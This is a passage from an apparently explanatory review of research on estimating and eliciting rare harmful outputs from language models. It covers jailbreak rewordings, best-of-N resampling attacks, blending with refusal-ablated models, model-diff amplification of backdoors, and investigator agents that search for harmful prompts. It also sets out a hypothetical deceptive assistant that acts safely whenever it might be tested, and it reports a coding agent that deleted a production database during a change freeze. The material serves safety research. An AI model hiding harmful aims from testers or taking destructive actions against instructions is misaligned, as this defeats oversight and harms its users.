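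The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive because many of the probabilities were already high. When no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, the forecast differed from the actual probability by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. The two methods performed about equally well on scores that combined ten questions. Jones and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it writes freely.

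The researchers also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. It was right 79% of the time when the two options' outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues write that forecasting for billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which seems optimistic. The ten riskiest of 1,000 prompts span one order of magnitude in rarity, and reaching 3 billion prompts means extending the line by another six and a half orders of magnitude.

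### One fixed answer in place of all harmful ones

For most of the misuse results, the researchers avoided sampling by computing the probability of one fixed answer, such as a specific sentence naming the ingredients of chlorine gas. A single pass through the model gives this probability, even if it is as low as one in a billion. To find the share of prompts whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold, they used only the probability of a key word given the words before it, which corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply.

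But a harmful answer can take many forms. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the order of the sentence gives an equally harmful answer that their measure misses. The probability of the fixed answer is therefore lower than the probability that the model gives some harmful answer, and the gap can differ from prompt to prompt. A prompt that leads the model to write a long numbered recipe might make the short sentence very unlikely, and would then rank among the safest. Angell and colleagues criticise handcrafted answers and offer their importance-sampling estimates as a replacement.

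A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues avoids the shortcut. They drew 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted the replies that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that no prompt would be worse than the worst one tested gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The method therefore also works when failures are counted in sampled replies, at least for prompts that fail often enough for a failure to appear in a few hundred replies.

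### Forecasting the worst of unseen rewordings

For their own forecast, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 prompts. The rewordings kept the meaning but could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording.

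They used the estimates for 30% of the prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one in 1,000 test prompts has a probability above 10%, for example, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one above that threshold. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts closely matched the results on the remaining prompts at various thresholds.

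They present the forecast as an application of extreme value theory, but they take F directly from the test prompts and fit no tail. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts, so this version can't forecast anything beyond the worst prompt already found. The set to predict was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Because the split was random, nearly every request must have had rewordings in both sets. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of the same requests, a much easier test than forecasting failures on new requests.

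A user can also keep resending one prompt instead of trying new ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates from a few attempts per prompt to many. The method fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each prompt's probability of success per attempt. With the paper's simulation parameters, 0.4 and 4, an attacker succeeds on 9% of prompts with one attempt each and on about 89% with 1,000. The forecast depends heavily on the curve's shape near zero, which is hard to estimate from a few attempts per prompt. The paper also warns that the fit and every extrapolation may change if the distribution shifts.

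### Blending the target with a less safe copy

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, keep the prompt fixed and extrapolate between two models, a method they call logit path extrapolation. Their target is Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The other model is a copy without its refusal direction, much like the steered models that Angell and colleagues use as proposals. At each token, the program blends the scores, or logits, that the two models give:

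blended score = α × (target's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's score)

It then draws the next token from the blended scores. The reply comes from the less safe model at α = 0 and from the target at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri observed that once the compliance rate (the share of replies that help with the harmful request) is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They fit a line to the part they can measure and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the target's compliance rate.

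A simple case shows why a straight line is plausible. Suppose the reply depends on one choice between a refusing token and a helping one. The target picks the helping token once in 10,000 times, and the less safe model picks it nine times in ten. The log odds of helping are the difference between the two tokens' scores, so they change exactly linearly with α. The blend helps 2.9% of the time at α = 0.5 and 0.17% of the time at α = 0.75. When the probability is small, it almost equals the odds, so the log probability follows nearly the same line. A real reply involves many choices among thousands of tokens. The line has only been observed in that case, and Pernice and Aranguri accept that it may not hold in other settings.

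To find the measurable range, they start at α = 0.95 and move down in steps of 0.05, drawing ten replies each time, until at least half comply. They then move back up with up to 100 replies per step until none comply, and fit the line to those results.

They tested the method on 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using 100,000 replies from the target to each prompt as a reference. They kept only the prompts with no compliance in 100 replies, then separated those with at least one compliant reply in 100,000 from those with none. Each method had to rank the first group above the second. AUROC measures success as the chance that a random prompt from the first group outranks a random prompt from the second, so guessing scores 0.5. Logit path extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies.

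That saving applies to ranking prompts by whether they ever fail, which is easier than estimating how often each one fails. If every extrapolated rate were 100 times too low, the ranking would be the same. Pernice and Aranguri compare extrapolated and measured rates for some individual prompts, but they give no average error. Their conclusion that the method "recovers the compliance rate" with 30 times fewer replies therefore claims more than the main experiment showed.

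They also report better results than a basic version of importance sampling, in which they drew whole replies from the copy without refusals and made none of the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even. The 30-fold saving isn't directly comparable to the 10- to 20-fold saving of Angell and colleagues, who were estimating rates.

### When the line bends

A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example of how the line could mislead, in which the unwanted behaviour is insulting the user. The less safe model often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon", while the target says "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. For the less safe model, the table uses assumed rates of one in two replies for "numbskull" and one in a billion for "buffoon".

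| α | "Numbskull" | "Buffoon" | Either insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 97 million | 1 in 17 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 840,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1 (the target) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |

With 100 replies per step, a tester would seldom see an insult beyond α = 0.4. The measured points would fit a straight line well, and extending that line would give a rate of about one in a million, but the true rate is eleven times higher. More samples at α = 0.5 wouldn't help, because the line is still straight there.

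Sampling the target model would expose the error. In 300,000 replies, the line predicts 0.3 insults, while the true rate would produce about 3.3. But a tester who can sample that many replies hardly needs the extrapolation. A check that needs fewer samples is to repeat the procedure with a less safe model made in a different way. If that model readily says "buffoon", its line will predict a rate near one in 100,000, and the disagreement will show that at least one line is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the lines are right, since both models might avoid the same insult.

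Forecasts across prompts can go wrong in a similar way. In the earlier example with 1,000 test prompts, suppose that one prompt in 20,000 is in an unusual dialect, and that the model answers such prompts harmfully half the time. The test has only a 5% chance of including one. If it includes none, the forecast will still be that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails once in 60 tries, although about five of those prompts will fail half the time. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can predict a model's scores on rare ones if its scores on common prompts carry little information about them.

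They found the problem on real prompts too. They took prompts with a toxicity flag from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a probability about 60 times too low for the worst prompt in a separate set of 2,050, even though that set was only about eight times as large.

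In Anthropic's misuse tests, by contrast, about two-thirds of the forecasts of the highest probability were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual fitting procedure tends to overestimate even when the tail is straight, because it assigns each of the highest scores a fixed rarity when the true rarity varies from sample to sample. A curved tail can raise or lower the forecast, and a missing kind of prompt lowers it. Mild overestimates on one set of prompts therefore don't guarantee that forecasts on another set will also be too high.

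A tester can look for such bends by holding back some of the scored prompts. With 100,000 scored prompts, the tester fits the line to a random 1,000, compares the forecast with the highest score among the other 99,000, and repeats this with new splits. In the dialect example, a few prompts would stand far above the line. But 100,000 prompts are too few to reveal a bend that begins at one prompt in ten million, where a developer would most want to use the forecast.

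Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until the forecast from a small set of prompts matches the highest scores in a large one. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or the error itself roughly eightfold. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

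The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, by giving the password away later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from the 4-billion-parameter model before training and another 8,064 after. The model revealed the password in 388 replies before training and in none after it.

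## Estimating rare outputs from the network's internals

Extrapolation works without an example of the rare failure, but it needs related failures that are common enough to show up in testing. Some failures may have no common related failures because only one specific input triggers them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, argues that neither sampling nor searching would find such an input. A tester would have to deduce the failure's probability from how the network computes its output.

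### A trigger that no search will find

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the case with an imaginary engineering assistant that suggests an action for each project description. The assistant hides its harmful aims. It makes safe suggestions whenever it might be in a test, and makes harmful ones only when it gets an input that it expects to see in real use but not in a test. That input might depend on the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone will probably solve one day.

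*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the simpler example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who think of this trigger can write prompts set in 2032. With the puzzle, they could know exactly what the trigger is and still be unable to produce it.

The Center uses logical formulas to show how someone might estimate the probability anyway. One short example has five true-or-false variables:

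(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Suppose the assistant acts catastrophically on any input that makes the whole formula true. Each bracket is false for only one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so a random input makes it true with probability 7/8. If the brackets were independent, all three would be true with probability (7/8)³, or 0.67. Checking all 32 combinations gives the exact probability, 0.625. With 200 brackets and hundreds of variables, nobody could check every combination, and random inputs would almost never make the formula true. The multiplication is still easy, and gives an estimate of about one in 400 billion.

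This estimate is right on average for random formulas but can be badly wrong for a formula that someone selected, and training selects a network's weights. The Center accepts this, and also that accurate estimates for every possible network are probably unachievable. It hopes that whatever information went into creating the trigger during training is also available to an estimator that follows the training.

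*ARC progress update* (Eric Neyman, 2025) describes a program that would run alongside training and build up a formal "explanation" of the network, possibly as large as the network itself and unreadable to people. An estimator would then calculate probabilities from the explanation. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the total cost would double, which Neyman considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

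The estimate wouldn't have to be precise to expose a deceptive assistant, because a harmless one would produce a catastrophic plan only by accident, which should be far less likely. But the tester would still need a detector with some chance of recognising the catastrophe, and a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every trigger, but nearly all of those inputs are gibberish, so a probability under it is a poor guide to real use. The Center itself gives the puzzle as an example of a trigger that more realistic test inputs could leave out.

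The argument shows that a probability can be easy to estimate even when an example is impossible to find. It is not evidence that real models contain hidden triggers, and it doesn't apply to most of the failures in earlier sections. Repeated sampling found Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies, and adaptive sampling found the fractions that gpt-oss got wrong. For failures like these, a method based on the internals is worth using only if it needs less compute than sampling or is more accurate.

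### One token from a small model

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on a task they call low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given property when plain sampling would almost never show it. The tester can specify the input distribution exactly, and a program can check whether an output has the property.

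Their version is the task that Parulekar and Liu later used to test splitting. The model always picks its highest-scoring next token, and the rare property is that this is a given target token t:

Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

Such an event is usually harmless, just a token that seldom comes first.

Wu and Hilton used three language models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew inputs of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions, sampling each token independently. One distribution produced hexadecimal characters, another produced Spanish tokens, and a third put capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". The researchers developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave much the same results.

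For each model and input distribution, the reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, and the tests used up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 model runs. In that many runs, plain sampling has about a 48% chance of producing a one-in-100,000 token at least once, and about a 0.007% chance for a one-in-a-billion token.

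### Searching for inputs

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to inputs. They draw inputs that are more likely to produce the target token, then weight each success by the input's original probability divided by its probability under the new sampling distribution.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) begins with 256 inputs from the original distribution. For each position in the input, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how much every possible token there would raise or lower the target's score. It averages these effects over the batch and combines them with those from earlier batches, giving recent ones more weight. If s_i(x) is the resulting estimate for token x at position i, and p_i(x) is that token's original probability, the new probability is

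q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) × e^(s_i(x)/T)

T controls how strongly the search favours tokens that raise the target's score. At T = 1, if one token raises the score by 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 7.4. The method draws the next 256 inputs from the new probabilities and repeats the process for 256 batches. Each batch gives a weighted estimate, and the final answer is the average of these estimates.

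ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can't represent a target that scores highly only when, say, the last two input tokens match. The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), handles such combinations. It changes one token at a time in a random walk that spends more time on whole inputs with a high target score.

### Recombining activations

The other two methods record the model's internal state on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from it, without searching for an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton call this approach activation extrapolation.

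Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and saves the vector of 512 numbers from which the model computes its final token scores. It rescales these vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then finds the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the target token come first, and uses the direction of that vector to split every saved vector into two parts:

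u = a + b

The part of u that lies along the chosen direction is a, and the rest is b. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, so any a could have occurred with any b. Pairing every a with every b gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target. For a given b, the values of a that would produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's and count those inside the interval without constructing every pair.

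To see why this helps, suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusual in a certain way, and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of being so. The target's probability is then one in 100 million, so the 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not include one where both are unusual. But they should include six or seven unusual a's and as many unusual b's. Pairing every a with every b therefore produces the target in about 43 of 4.3 billion pairs, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million.

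Pairing doesn't help if the target depends on a alone, because it adds no new values of a. A more serious problem is that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton found that giving QLD many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. They blame the assumption that the parts are independent, since more samples would have fixed the first problem.

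The last method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's score is below the highest score on each input, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero.

### How the four methods ranked

The main score was the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

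A perfect estimate scores zero, a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4, and a tenfold underestimate scores 6.7. The table gives the average scores over the eight input distributions. The first column shows the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling.

| Model | Constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| Two layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
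| Four layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model size, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. But none of the methods was very accurate. The best result on the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, is slightly worse than the loss from overestimating every probability tenfold.

The results also differ widely between inputs, which the averages don't show. On random Spanish tokens, QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes. With four layers, on a pattern of the form "A for American R for Return", MHIS scored 0.55 and ITGIS scored 2.30. QLD's advantage over a constant guess shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four, which is discouraging for using it on a large model.

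QLD and ITGIS have equal budgets for a single target, but QLD takes less compute if the tester cares about many tokens. It can reuse the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while ITGIS needs new runs for each one, or about 17 million in total.

The ranking also depends on a correction that Parulekar and Liu criticise. An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each raw estimate q with aq^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and input distribution. This turns every zero into b, so a method that found no such input is scored as if it had made a well-informed guess. Choosing b requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

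Parulekar and Liu's loss stays finite at zero, so it needs no such correction. Their splitting method, GA-AMLS, did well when the loss was roughly symmetric, and importance sampling no longer came first on any of the three models. Wu and Hilton had also tried a symmetric score and found the same ranking as before, but they used a similar correction, which probably explains at least part of the disagreement.

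### Why Wu and Hilton still favour the internals

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

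As with the logical formula, this works only if nobody selected the output. If a programmer had produced the output by scrambling a common phrase, and the test inputs often included that phrase, the estimate would be far too low.

Their other reason is that a developer who can estimate the probability of a failure can also train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate from activations could let them reduce the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it.

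The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS. The researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation, so the experiment probably understates how well sampling can work.

QLD would not detect a well-hidden trigger. It learns only from activations on ordinary inputs. If the part of the network that responds to the trigger stays inactive on all of them, the a's and b's contain no sign of it, and neither do their recombinations. To detect the trigger, an estimator would have to work from the network's weights, which include that part even when no input activates it.

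### Estimates without any samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) work directly from the weights. (Gabriel Wu, Hilton's co-author on the earlier paper, is a different person.) They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are much simpler than language models. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to every number, typically replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and the goal is to estimate the network's average output over those inputs.

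For a single normally distributed number z with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one line of calculus shows that the average of max(z, 0) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 random draws would typically leave an error of about 1.5%.

Later layers are harder because they add up many outputs that are no longer normally distributed. The method, cumulant propagation, describes the numbers in each layer with statistics called cumulants. The first are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. To get the output's cumulants up to a chosen order K, the program starts from the known input distribution and calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, without running any inputs through the network.

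The approximation's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the layer width n grows. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their fastest version needs about 1/n as much computation as plain sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. At a width of 256, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, the highest-order version they tried did worse than sampling.

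They also tested the method on rare events by estimating the chance that a number in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 plain samples, and its relative error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that error. The method still beat the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

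These results depend on the weights being random. Training creates connections between layers that the method can miss. In another of the Center's examples, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but a program that models one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

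Wu and colleagues offer no guarantee for trained networks. When they used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because its weights were no longer random. They suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. They also conjecture that deduction could match any estimation method, including sampling, given a record of how training produced the weights. They acknowledge that this is a bold claim, since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

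### From one token to a harmful act

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could just block it. The failures that matter usually take many tokens or many actions. In principle, their definition covers these too. For example, a tester could estimate how often a model writes faulty code by counting an output as a failure whenever GPT-4 classifies the code as buggy.

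Using a grader to decide which replies count makes the question precise but much harder to answer from the internals. A 500-token reply takes about 500 passes through the network, and the token chosen in each pass becomes part of the input to the next. The tester would have to model all of these passes and then the grader's reasoning. QLD models only one vector from one pass, and cumulant propagation already performs poorly on a much simpler network with eight layers.

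A comment on the Center's 2024 post, *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, questions whether methods for one network would work on systems built from many model calls. It also argues that if a single pass through a weaker model were enough to recognise a catastrophic action, a developer could solve most of the problem by checking outputs during use. In the Center's scenario, checking every output would cost too much. This is more plausible if the detector investigates each action at length, but such a detector is much harder to analyse from its internals.

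Real prompts are a further obstacle because their tokens are not independent. QLD needs only recorded activations, so a tester could already apply it to real conversations. Cumulant propagation needs a mathematical description of the inputs, but for real data a developer has only examples. Wu and colleagues list extending the method to real data as an open problem.

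## Searching for one failure instead of a rate

A developer who learns that its coding agent can delete a customer's database will want to fix the agent, whether that would happen once in a million runs or once in ten million. *Toward a public science of model behavior* recounts that in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a startup's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, wiping records for more than a thousand companies. Seeing one such run in testing before release would have been reason enough to act.

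Some researchers search for examples of a failure instead of estimating its rate. This is easier because they can sample from whatever distribution produces a failure fastest and, unlike with importance sampling, don't have to convert the results back into a probability. Developers can also use an example to train the model against the failure, look for its cause, and check whether the next version still fails in the same way.

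### Keeping the replies that differ most

A tester who samples 1,000 replies to a harmful request may get 999 refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), that reduces this waste by abandoning most replies early. It relies on the observation that refusals tend to resemble each other while harmful replies look different.

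To end up with 64 replies of 512 tokens, the program has the unchanged model start 1,024 replies and pauses each after 64 tokens. It keeps a varied set of 256, extends those by another 64 tokens, keeps 64 of them and lets the model finish. To compare two partial replies, it averages the model's last-layer activations over each one and takes the angle between the two averages as the distance d. It then looks for the subset A with the highest

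value(A) = average q(s) + λ × average d(s, s′)

The first average is over the replies in the subset, and the second is over all pairs of those replies. The quality q(s) is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities, which penalizes incoherent text, and λ sets how much variety counts. Checking every subset would take too long, so the program adds one reply at a time, choosing the best addition at each step. The resulting subset always has at least half the highest possible value.

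Suppose 1,000 of the 1,024 openings are refusals and 24 begin to help. A random selection of 64 would include one or two of the 24, but PDPS should keep more of them because they are far from the refusals. PDPS selects openings without a grader, so it can keep kinds of failure that a grader would have discarded. A grader still has to judge the finished replies.

Hajra and colleagues tested PDPS on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the average share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

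| Finished replies per request | Plain sampling | PDPS |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

With 64 finished replies, PDPS exposed at least 97% as many requests as 1,024 plain samples did, for every combination of model and benchmark. The paper reports that PDPS took 8% to 29% of the sampling time the 1,024 samples needed, measured on two of the models. The 8% comes from replies of 4,096 tokens, where abandoning a reply early saves the most time. The success rates come from replies of 512 tokens, and at that length PDPS took 29% of the time on Qwen3-14B.

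The failure counts may be too high. With 1,024 plain samples, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply to at least 98% of the requests in each benchmark. Using a different benchmark and grader, Angell and colleagues found harmful replies from the same model for only 64% of requests in 10,000 samples. Easier requests or more lenient grading could explain the gap. Lenient grading would be a particular problem here, because a method that favours unusual replies may also favour the ones a grader misjudges.

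PDPS also can't keep an opening that the model never wrote. If the first 64 tokens decide whether a reply fails, and only one opening in a million leads to failure, a pool of 1,024 openings has a 0.1% chance of containing such an opening. Hajra and colleagues acknowledge that finding very rare failures may require an impractical number of samples. On one benchmark, 1,024 plain samples from Qwen3-32B included harmful replies to 56% of requests, while PDPS with 64 finished replies found them for 43%.

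The harmful replies that each method found were useful for training a model to avoid such replies. In a test with 64 plain samples per request, the share of requests with a harmful reply fell from 75% to 36% after training on plain samples, and to 24% after training on PDPS samples.

### Better prompts or more replies

Most automated searches instead revise a harmful request many times, and often sample a single reply to the final version. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between improving a prompt and resampling replies to it. They used five existing search methods on four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. One step of prompt search took as much computing as generating 35 to 392 replies, depending on the method.

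Suppose the budget is 100 replies and a step uses the equivalent of 92, as it did for one method. That leaves eight replies, so the step is worthwhile only if it makes each reply at least 12.5 times as likely to fail. With a budget of 1,000 replies, an increase of about 10% in that likelihood is enough.

The existing methods sampled far too few replies. Drawing 100 to 200 replies instead of one achieved the same harmfulness with up to 100 times less computing, because the search could stop much earlier. With the same amount of computing, resampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Only one of the five methods clearly and consistently improved its prompts, and a second did so to a lesser extent. Some of what looks like skilful prompt search is therefore probably repeated sampling.

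Resampling also changed which model looked safer. Under one search method, Gemma 3 1B appeared more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply per prompt but less robust with 50 replies. Beyer and colleagues did not test larger models, so the best division of effort could be quite different for a commercial system.

### Amplifying what training changed

Both approaches need some idea of which requests to test. A developer who has just retrained a model may have a vaguer worry, that the training has introduced some rare behaviour nobody thought to look for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, describes a way to make such behaviour more common. At each token, the program runs the model from before the training and the model from after it, and exaggerates the difference between their scores:

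amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

It then draws the next token from the amplified scores. Suppose a reply turns harmful at a single token, and training has raised that token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the amplified probability is about one in 100.

The same formula makes a behaviour rarer if training reduced it. If training had lowered the probability from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the amplified model would produce the token about once in a million times. Amplification therefore suits behaviour that training added or strengthened. It would tend to hide harmful replies left over from earlier training that later safety training made less likely.

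Aranguri and McGrath tried the method in three settings.

| Setting | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad, answering an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a training run, answering one harmful request | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a hidden trigger, on prompts without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

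The OLMo result is the most useful for a developer. The fully trained model complied with the request about once in 100 replies, and amplification revealed this tendency 5% of the way through training. But the result covers a single prompt, and many of the replies counted as harmful were mild, such as unkind remarks about a birthday party.

The hidden-trigger test was easier than it sounds because the model sometimes gave itself away. It was supposed to repeat a hostile phrase only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt, but it occasionally did so without the marker. Aranguri and McGrath would therefore like better test models. Amplification could not expose a trigger that had no effect on the model's responses to ordinary prompts.

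The tester also has to confirm that the target model produces the failure found in the amplified model. Plain sampling again takes about 3/p samples to do this, which is practical at one in 10,000 but not at one in a billion. The tester can't calculate the target's failure rate from the amplified rate either, because the size of the increase varies. In the medical tests, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, depending on the training data. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviour, not to measure its prevalence. Logit path extrapolation, by Pernice and Aranguri, uses similar blending to estimate the rate.

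Three other papers extend this idea. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* amplifies the difference between outputs that follow two contrasting lines of reasoning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* combines amplified score differences with a second method that isolates implanted behaviour in the weights. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* has a language model look for differences between two models and check that they are real.

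### Training a model to find the prompts

A language model can also run the search. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained investigator models to find prompts that cause a given behaviour. An investigator first learns to guess the prompt that led to a given output. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for prompts that make the target behaviour more likely, and a further procedure steers each round of training towards prompts that earlier rounds missed. The investigators elicited every harmful behaviour in a standard benchmark, and hallucinations 85% of the time.

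Reinforcement learning has difficulty with rare failures. If one prompt leads to a failure once in 10,000 replies and another once in a billion, a few samples from each will almost certainly all get a reward of zero, so the investigator can't learn that the first prompt is better. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a researcher from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems, describes her group's solution. They sample from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more often, and use its replies to calculate a smoother reward called the propensity bound.

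The bound comes from the importance-sampling identity. Take the simplest case, in which the grader's verdict is yes or no and the proposal Q writes only failures in reply to prompt c. The average of P(x)/Q(x) over its replies is then at most p(c), the target's probability of failing, and equals it if Q can write every failure that the target can. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

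ln p(c) ≥ average over Q of [ln P(x) − ln Q(x)]

Suppose half of the proposal's replies have a weight of one in 1,000 and the other half one in 100,000. The average weight gives a probability of about one in 2,000, and the bound gives one in 10,000. The bound is lower but much less sensitive to a few extreme weights.

The version used in training replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes the reward as the behaviour score plus a correction for how likely the reply is under the target relative to the proposal. The investigator can therefore improve its prompts before the target has failed once. When the prompts start to work, ordinary replies from the target also become informative.

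A valid lower bound can still be far too low to be useful. The gap grows with every token at which the proposal differs from how the target would write a failure. If the mismatch (measured as relative entropy) averages 0.05 nats per token, the bound for a 500-token reply is about 70 billion times smaller than the true probability. The bound also applies to only one prompt and doesn't measure how often anyone would send that prompt.

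Transluce trained investigators with this reward to write realistic prompts. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the group, the investigators found previously unknown behaviour in open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

### A catalogue of odd behaviour

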